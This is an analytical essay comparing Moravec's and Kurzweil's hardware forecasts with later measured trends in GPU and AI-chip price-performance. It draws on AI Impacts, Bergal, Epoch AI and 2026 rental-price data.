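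Other estimates of the brain's computing power implied very different hourly costs. Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations a second implied $1,000 an hour. Participants in a workshop held by Sandberg and Bostrom considered three levels of detail most plausible for brain emulation, and these needed 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The last would have cost $1 trillion an hour. With prices falling tenfold every four years, Grace's dates for competing with a $100-an-hour worker ran from 2009 to 2055, a spread due far more to uncertainty about the brain than to uncertainty about computer prices.

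### Kurzweil's model of accelerating growth

Kurzweil plotted instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, for 49 "famous" calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found that this measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

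His explanation is a feedback loop between computing power per unit cost (V) and knowledge of how to build computers (W). He gave the clearest version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Power is proportional to knowledge, and better computers help engineers to add knowledge faster:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these equations give ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil then let spending on computation (N) grow exponentially as well, and made the growth of knowledge depend on the total computation in use:

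N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV

Knowledge now grows at a rate of c₁c₂N, which rises along with spending. The solution is a double exponential, with one exponential inside the exponent of another:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

(The 2001 essay has a slip here. Its final formula simplifies to an exponential of t², which accelerates much more slowly.)

For the twentieth-century data, Kurzweil gave this curve for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

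S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The first term in the exponent is 6.00 in 1900 and 20.40 in 2000. The growth rate therefore rises 3.4-fold in a century, and the doubling time shrinks by the same factor:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^-5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.9 years |

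The fitted curve is hard to reconcile with the model behind it. A 3.4-fold rise in a century is 1.2% a year, which in the model must also be the growth rate of spending on computation. Kurzweil put that spending at about $1 trillion a year in 2005. Growth of 1.2% a year would imply about $280 billion in 1900, when the machines were mechanical calculators and census tabulators. Spending must have grown much faster, so the model predicts much sharper acceleration than Kurzweil found. The formula is better read as a summary of his data than as a consequence of the feedback loop.

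Kurzweil first estimated the brain's computing capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In 2005 he used 10^16, which he thought enough to reproduce the function of every brain region, and estimated that a detailed simulation of every neuron would take 10^19. In both the earlier forecast and the 2005 one, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023. His curve is so steep by then that $1,000 would buy a thousand times that capacity only about eight years later.

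### Both forecasts against later hardware

Moravec's hardware forecast came true early. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card that sold for $1,600 in 2023, has a peak of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision (FP32), almost three times what Grace's conversion requires for 100 million MIPS. Cheaper cards such as AMD's RX 7600 bring the cost below $1,000. The original forecast was also more accurate than Moravec's 2009 revision, which allowed another 20 or 30 years because he thought cost reductions had slowed.

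Graphics cards should count for Moravec's purpose, even if they are not general-purpose computers, because they run most AI programs well. Moravec did distinguish between specialized and general computing power for Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for anything else, but graphics cards are much more flexible than chess chips.

Kurzweil's curve did much worse. The 2023 prices and speeds below come from *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, and the comments under it. The post labels the FP32 speeds of the two consumer cards as 8-bit. The table corrects this and leaves out the doubled speeds that makers advertise for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

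The latest entry is Google's Ironwood, a 2025 AI chip that competes with GPUs. LongPort's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* reports that Google sold about 400,000 of them to the AI company Anthropic for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. Ironwood's peak speed is about 4.6 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision.

| Chip | Precision | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from Kurzweil's curve | Year the curve reached this level |
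|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 7600 (2023) | FP32 | 8.0 × 10^13 | 135-fold | 2016 |
| RTX 4090 (2023 price) | FP32 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 210-fold | 2016 |
| RTX 4090 (2023 price) | FP16 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 52-fold | 2018 |
| RTX 4090 (2023 price) | FP8 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26-fold | 2019 |
| Ironwood (2025) | FP8 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 270-fold | 2017 |

Adjusting for inflation since 2000 would narrow these gaps by a factor of slightly less than two. But Kurzweil priced whole computers, so including the cost of the computer that a graphics card needs would widen them again. Ironwood looks worse than the RTX 4090 partly because data-centre chips cost more for the same arithmetic.

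Kurzweil wrote in a note to his essay that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations of neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. On a generous reading, this lowers his 2023 forecast for conventional arithmetic to about 10^14, which the RX 7600 almost reached. But the FP8 row covers neural-network arithmetic, for which his forecast was still 26 times too high.

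Most of the remaining error comes from Kurzweil's assumption that growth would accelerate further, which made the forecast about eight times worse. If he had assumed that the growth rate of 2000 would continue, he would have forecast 1.4 × 10^15 for 2023, within a factor of four of the RTX 4090's FP8 speed.

The LessWrong post nevertheless places the RX 7600 on Kurzweil's trend and concludes that the acceleration has lasted 123 years. A hundredfold shortfall is easy to miss on a chart that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. The post suggests that price-performance could improve about 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with tenfold on an ordinary exponential. Price-performance would have to improve 35,000-fold from the RX 7600's level to return to Kurzweil's formula by 2030.

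### Kurzweil's figures of 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes the trend differently. His main chart shows the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023, which he calls a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time. He puts the current doubling time at about 16 months, longer than the 12 months he reported in 2001.

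Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* says that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. His old formula gives a 220,000-fold gain over the same period, about 20 times as much. The formula was also too high for 2005 itself. Honigmann's review of the book puts that year's level at around 12 million computations per second per dollar, about a quarter of what the formula gives.

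In a talk that year, transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil said the chart started at 0.000007 calculations a second per constant dollar in 1939. It ended with a Google computer at 130 billion, and he added a new NVIDIA chip at half a trillion. He called the total gain 75 quadrillion-fold, which is 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 1.5 years. The end point varies between his interviews. He gives a 20-quadrillion-fold gain for the same chart in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, which matches the Google machine. He told Science Friday that the final value was 135 billion but still claimed a 75-quadrillion-fold gain. The fourfold difference hardly changes an average over 85 years, but it equals three years of growth at the recent pace.

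The Google figure also depends on the price assigned to a chip that customers rent. The LessWrong post estimates a price of $4,730 for the TPU v5e, a Google chip from 2023, within a range of $3,000 to $6,000, based partly on hourly rental rates. At 3.93 × 10^14 8-bit operations a second, that range gives 66 to 131 billion operations a second per dollar. If this was Kurzweil's Google computer, his figure of 130 billion implies 8-bit arithmetic and a price near the bottom of the range.

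### Objections to the curves

Kurzweil chose machines because they were famous and gave no rule for including them. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, the source list for the 2005 version of his chart, consists mostly of online timelines, computer magazines and histories. It also includes Moravec's data, so the two curves are not independent evidence.

However, the acceleration does not seem to come from selective choice of data. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) used a different database and kept only the machines that set a new record. They tested six measures of storage, communication and computing, including speed per dollar. They rejected a constant growth rate for all six, even after allowing for errors that persist from one year to the next.

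Mixed units are a more damaging problem. A single chart compares additions on a mechanical calculator, instructions on a computer and 8-bit operations on an AI chip. The RTX 4090 is eight times faster at FP8 than at FP32, a difference of three doublings. Removing three doublings from Kurzweil's 56 raises the average doubling time over the whole century only from 1.5 years to 1.6. The effect is much larger over short periods. If an eightfold switch in precision accounts for part of the 11,200-fold gain since 2005, the underlying doubling time was about 21 months, not 16.

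The third objection is to fitting one curve across changes of technology. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, argued that people had stretched Moore's law far beyond Moore's own assumptions, from chip manufacturing costs to processor performance and even social development. Kurzweil could answer that his data do not depend on Moore's law. He accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but a successor had already taken over at least four times. He favoured three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, as the next successor. The gains up to 2023 instead came largely from graphics processors and shorter number formats.

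Four successful handovers between technologies are thin evidence that the next will come on time, and even weaker evidence of how fast growth will be afterwards. Nagy and colleagues compared Kurzweil's double exponential with two other shapes. One was a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break, similar to Nordhaus's account of the 1940s. The other was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. All three fitted the past about equally well, with the double exponential narrowly third, but their extrapolations diverged enormously. The twentieth-century data therefore supported Kurzweil's claim that growth had accelerated, but gave little reason to expect his particular curve to continue.

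### Enough hardware and human-level AI

Neither curve can show that a machine with a brain's computing power will be as capable as a person. Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient." He expected the software to come largely from detailed brain scans, made by billions of robots the size of blood cells by 2030. Moravec was more confident that software would follow hardware. He pointed out that good programs for reading printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and that programs able to learn new typefaces appeared when those computers passed 100 MIPS.

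In his 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964. Rosenblatt said that adding layers would overcome the weaknesses of his one-layer neural network, though he had not tried it. Networks with many layers became practical only in the 2010s, after price-performance had improved by a factor of about 2.8 billion since 1969. The story suggests that inadequate hardware held back an important idea for decades, but it rests on Kurzweil's memory, and he notes that these networks also needed far more training data.

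Moravec's estimate and Grace's prices together imply that a brain's worth of computation was cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker by about 2009. No human-level AI appeared then. Either the estimate was too low or the software took many more years to develop, and the hardware record is not enough to tell which.

Prices have fallen much further since. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that using an Ironwood chip costs Google $1.03 an hour. At the chip's peak 8-bit speed, Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations a second would cost about $2.20 an hour, compared with Grace's figure of $1,000 in 2015. The computing power Moravec estimated for a brain would cost less than a cent an hour. Part of this drop comes from the lower precision of 8-bit arithmetic.

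These costs cover running a mind but not training one. Moravec anticipated the need for separate training and imagined supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would learn from large data sets and copy the results into every robot. A brain working at Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations a second would perform about 10^25 in 30 years. The training run for Grok 4 used about 50 times as many operations, more than any $1,000 machine could have performed in a reasonable time.

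## AI Impacts' hardware price estimates and what later data show

When Grace checked Moravec's forecast, she assumed that computing prices fall tenfold every four years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which compares four existing series, gives the same rate for the previous quarter century. AI Impacts estimated that since the 1940s, MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold about every 5 years and FLOP/s per dollar about every 7.7 years.

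| Series | Where the data come from | Measure | Tenfold time, long run | Tenfold time, latest decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 draft | largely Moravec | standard operations, close to MIPS | about 5 years | about 4 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | McCallum | MIPS | 5.6 years (5.3–5.9) | 3.5 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | McCallum | FLOP/s | 7.7 years (6.5–9.2) | no estimate |
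| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014 | Koh and Magee, largely Moravec | MIPS | about 5 years | 4 years |
| Wikipedia | its own list | FLOP/s | 3.9 years | about 3 years |

The agreement between Nordhaus's estimate and Muehlhauser and Rieber's is weak evidence, because both series rest largely on Moravec's list of machines. Sandberg and Bostrom provide a better check because they used John McCallum's list of processor prices, which does not appear to draw directly on Moravec's, although AI Impacts suspected that the two lists had similar original sources. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals from a bootstrap, which refits the trend many times to random resamples of the data. They measure the scatter within McCallum's list but not any errors in it.

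AI Impacts also found a mismatch of about seven orders of magnitude between Nordhaus's early figures and other sources, and thought he had mislabelled the axis of his cost chart. Such an error would not change the growth rate.

The FLOP/s estimate depends on a single source, Sandberg and Bostrom. AI Impacts relied on them because Wikipedia's list had only two entries from before 1990, and half an hour of trying to confirm its 2015 entry was unsuccessful. The conversion that Grace took from Sandberg and Bostrom, with its exponent of 0.89, explains some of the difference between the two rates. Applied to speed per dollar, it would lengthen the time for a tenfold improvement from 5.6 years to 6.3, which is about a third of the gap between 5.6 and 7.7. The choice of unit matters over long periods, since the improvements implied by the two rates differ by a factor of about 30 after 30 years.

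### The apparent slowdown of 2017

In 2017 AI Impacts asked whether prices were still following the long-run trend. An error of one order of magnitude hardly matters to a trend measured over 75 years but would obscure one measured over five. Accurate figures were hard to find. Some sources gave "FLOPS" without explaining what they had measured, and two benchmarks gave substantially different results for the same machines at different dates, apparently because someone had updated the tests. The researchers caught many mistakes by noticing unbelievable results, and they warned that the remaining errors were probably skewed towards believable results.

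The analysis covered only GPUs because they were the cheapest source of computation. Using peak FP32 speeds and launch prices, AI Impacts estimated a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, much slower than the earlier rate of tenfold every four years. It then repeated the estimate with measured speeds from Passmark, a website that publishes benchmark scores and prices. From archived copies of Passmark's list of the 50 best-value GPUs, it calculated a doubling time of 3.7 years, or a tenfold gain every 12 years.

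Peak and measured speeds therefore gave similar trends in this period, but the trends can diverge if utilisation falls. Peak figures also became harder to reach when NVIDIA introduced Tensor Cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that NVIDIA calculates its peak speeds at a boosted clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats.

FP64 price-performance did not improve for five years and then got worse. AI Impacts disregarded this because chip designers seemed to be sacrificing FP64 speed for FP32 speed. The same argument soon applied to FP32, as designers gave more of each chip to FP16.

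### Bergal's separate trends

Asya Bergal separated these kinds of arithmetic in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). She also tracked the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Tensor Cores perform only this kind of operation, and neural networks use it heavily.

For each kind, Bergal used makers' recommended launch prices and the prices shops and resellers later charged for the chips. She adjusted both sets for inflation and followed the cheapest hardware at each date. She first removed the lowest 5% of resale prices, since a few cut-price cards on eBay would not affect AI progress.

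| Arithmetic | Tenfold time, launch prices | Doubling time | Tenfold time, resale prices (95% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 years | 3.8 years | 17 years (16.3–18.1) | 5.1 years |
| FP16 | 8 years | 2.4 years | 10 years (8.8–11) | 3.0 years |
| FP16 fused multiply-add | 4 years | 1.2 years | 4.5 years (4–5.2) | 1.4 years |

The FP32 trends start in 2007 for launch prices and 2011 for resale prices, while the FP16 trends start in 2014 or 2015. All of them end in January 2020.

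Resale prices give slower progress in every row. For FP32, starting both series in 2011 raises the launch-price figure only to 13.5 years, so the different start dates explain less than a quarter of the gap. Bergal preferred resale prices because they are closer to what people pay and include older chips that have become cheaper. Demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed prices up in 2017, but stopping the FP32 series in 2016 still gives a tenfold time of 16 years. (For FP16 before the mining boom, the page gives a fall of 14% a year and a tenfold time of 8 years. These do not match, since 14% a year implies about 15 years.)

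Later summaries report different rates. Epoch AI gives Bergal's FP32 doubling time as 4.4 years, which is close to the average of her two results but matches neither. It gives her fused multiply-add doubling time as 1.8 years, which is longer than both of her results for that measure.

### How the same chips can double in 1.2 years or 4.4

Over the 5.3 years from September 2014 to January 2020, the FP32 speed per dollar of the best-value GPUs would grow 2.3-fold if it doubled every 4.4 years. Their fused multiply-add speed per dollar would grow 21-fold if it doubled every 1.2 years. Both rates can hold for the same chips if the old ones performed the two kinds of operation equally fast and the new ones perform fused multiply-adds nine times as fast as FP32 operations. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a jump of about this size in NVIDIA's FP16 speed, which FP16 circuits and Tensor Cores together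 raised by roughly an order of magnitude.

Over a short window, such a jump looks like a permanent trend. If the same ninefold jump happened once in 20 years, with FP32 still doubling every 4.4 years, the doubling time for fused multiply-adds would be 2.6 years. Bergal saw the problem and suggested that FP16's faster growth might reflect "catching up" as designers gave it more of the chip, rather than more fundamental progress.

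Later hardware supports her FP32 rate at launch prices. The cheapest FP32 speed she found cost 3 cents per billion FLOP/s, on a card from 2017, and no one claimed a $20 reward for finding anything cheaper. At 2023 prices, AMD's RX 7600 offered about 2.9 times as much FP32 speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. That implies a doubling time of about four years, compared with her estimate of 3.8, though the 3-cent figure is rounded, so the doubling time could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 5 years. But by then FP32 had become a poor guide to the cost of AI, because developers were training large models mostly in 16-bit formats.

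### Epoch AI's 470 GPUs

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two existing datasets into a larger sample of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted a trend to all of them instead of only the cheapest. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, almost exactly the rate Cotra had assumed.

| Sample | Number of GPUs | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 |
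| Best value each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 |
| Used in machine learning research, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 |
| GPUs with FP16 data | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69–3.62 |

Restricting the sample to the best-value chips lengthens the doubling time by half a year, so typical chips were catching up with the best ones. This restriction explains only part of the difference from Bergal's 3.8 years, and the rest presumably comes from the choice of chips and dates. The GPUs used in research improved faster, but Epoch AI thought this might only be because laboratories had begun to buy better hardware.

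The FP16 result seems to contradict Bergal's fast trend for fused multiply-adds. Epoch AI pointed out that she had fitted a line to about nine record-setting chips, too few for a confident estimate. Epoch AI's own FP16 interval is also wide enough to include a doubling time of 1.7 years, though not 1.2 years.

### Data-centre chips up to 2025

Most of the money spent on AI hardware now goes to data-centre chips. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' NVIDIA data for 2007 to 2025, speed per dollar at launch prices grew 40.8% a year for FP16, doubling every 2.0 years, and 31.3% a year for FP32, doubling every 2.5 years. These rates are not adjusted for inflation, so growth in constant dollars was somewhat faster.

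Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their results with earlier work by Epoch AI, which found growth of 30% a year at both FP32 and FP16. The FP32 results are almost identical. The FP16 results differ because Epoch AI fitted separate trends for ordinary cores and Tensor Cores, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues switched to Tensor Core speeds as soon as chips had them. Switching better measures what a buyer gained, because Tensor Cores take up chip space that could have gone to ordinary cores, but it also adds a one-off jump to the trend. The FP32 figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues include TF32, a Tensor Core format that keeps fewer digits than true FP32.

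Prices are the weak point in the data because NVIDIA usually publishes no retail price for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of their 102 chips from the per-dollar analysis.

Epoch AI now measures price-performance differently, dividing the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the money buyers spent on them, so popular chips count for more. It measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision doesn't raise its measured performance. On this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

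The measured growth rate depends heavily on the period chosen. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, equivalent to a doubling every 12 years, then rose to roughly a doubling every year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Three years of data that include one change of chip generation cannot establish a long-run rate, and the longer record suggests slower growth. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s.

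The choice of price also affects the result. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, but values NVIDIA's at the sale price, which includes a large profit. On this basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought almost six times as much performance as a dollar spent on NVIDIA's H100. An outside customer would have seen a smaller advantage.

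Differences in numerical precision can still distort simple comparisons between chips. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but performed 17 times as much computation per dollar, which implies that it was about 100 times as fast. In 16-bit arithmetic the H100 is only about 50 times as fast, so Epoch AI probably compared 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit on the P100. Using 16-bit arithmetic for both chips halves the gain per dollar and lengthens the doubling time from 1.5 years to about 2. Common AI formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for further gains from lower precision.

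Many readers will see this trend in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which shows FP32 speed per dollar of launch price, in 2024 dollars. It covers only GPUs that developers have used to train notable AI models or that makers designed for machine learning. Using FP32 keeps the series consistent but leaves out most of the benefit of newer number formats. The series is not independent evidence, because Our World in Data takes the hardware data from Epoch AI. Other modern series also share sources, as the older ones shared Moravec's list. Del Sozzo and colleagues took some prices from Epoch AI, and both they and Bergal used the GPU database TechPowerUp.

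### Rents and purchase prices in 2026

The sales data behind Epoch AI's 49% figure end in December 2025, and renting AI chips became much more expensive in 2026. Digital Citizen reported that renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour at the start of the year and nearly $3 by the middle. The hourly price of the newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. In October the cloud provider Nebius raised its hourly rates for four NVIDIA models by 17% to 21%, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour by late November.

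These figures come from different indexes, which can differ widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A gap of that size is too small to explain the near-doubling of the B200's rent. Even by the lower measure, the H100's rent had risen about 40% since January, so a dollar of rent bought over a quarter less computation on the same chip.

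Indexes that group chips by age require more careful reading. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), the median rent for the newest group rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Much of this increase probably reflects the arrival of faster chips such as the B300, which were not available in 2024. Rents for 2020–2023 chips rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and rents for older chips fell.

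There is much less evidence on purchase prices, and it shows no clear rise. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), by the GPU rental company Spheron, found H100 cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July. Epoch AI estimated the 2025 price at $26,000. Even a steady price is unusual for a chip launched in 2022, because faster successors normally make old hardware cheaper.

A new chip's improvement in performance per dollar can also depend on whether it is measured by purchase price or by rent. Using purchase prices, Epoch AI gives the GB200, a Blackwell product, about 1.75 times the H100's performance per dollar. But in January 2026 a B200 cost about 2.5 times as much to rent as an H100 and was about 2.3 times as fast at FP16, so someone renting for 16-bit work gained nothing in peak speed per dollar by choosing the newer chip. The difference presumably went to the cloud provider or paid for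 the B200's larger memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic.

### Memory, networking and power

A $26,000 H100 that runs for four years costs about 74 cents an hour, roughly a quarter of its hourly rental price in October. The rest of the rental price has to cover the server, networking, electricity, building, idle time and the provider's profit.

Memory is the largest cost within the chip. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The logic that does the arithmetic accounted for only about 13%. Memory bandwidth per dollar has also grown slowly, at 7.8% a year in data from Del Sozzo and colleagues. Over ten years, a dollar would buy 31 times as much FP16 speed but only about twice as much bandwidth.

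These component costs exclude networking equipment, ordinary processors, storage, cooling and buildings. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The brokerage Bernstein, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, attributes about 6% of the total to generators and turbines, 5% to transformers, 4% to backup power supplies and 4% to cooling. A modern chip draws about 1,000 watts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs only about 8 cents an hour.

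These extra costs raise the price of computation and also slow its decline, because the cost of power and cooling equipment depends on the watts a chip draws, and energy efficiency is improving more slowly than chip price-performance. Epoch AI says efficiency grows roughly 40% a year, but also that it doubles every 2.7 years, which would be 29% a year. If the $14 billion per gigawatt stays constant and all computing hardware improves at the chips' 49% a year, the price-performance of the whole data centre improves by 42% to 46% in the first year, depending on which efficiency figure is used.
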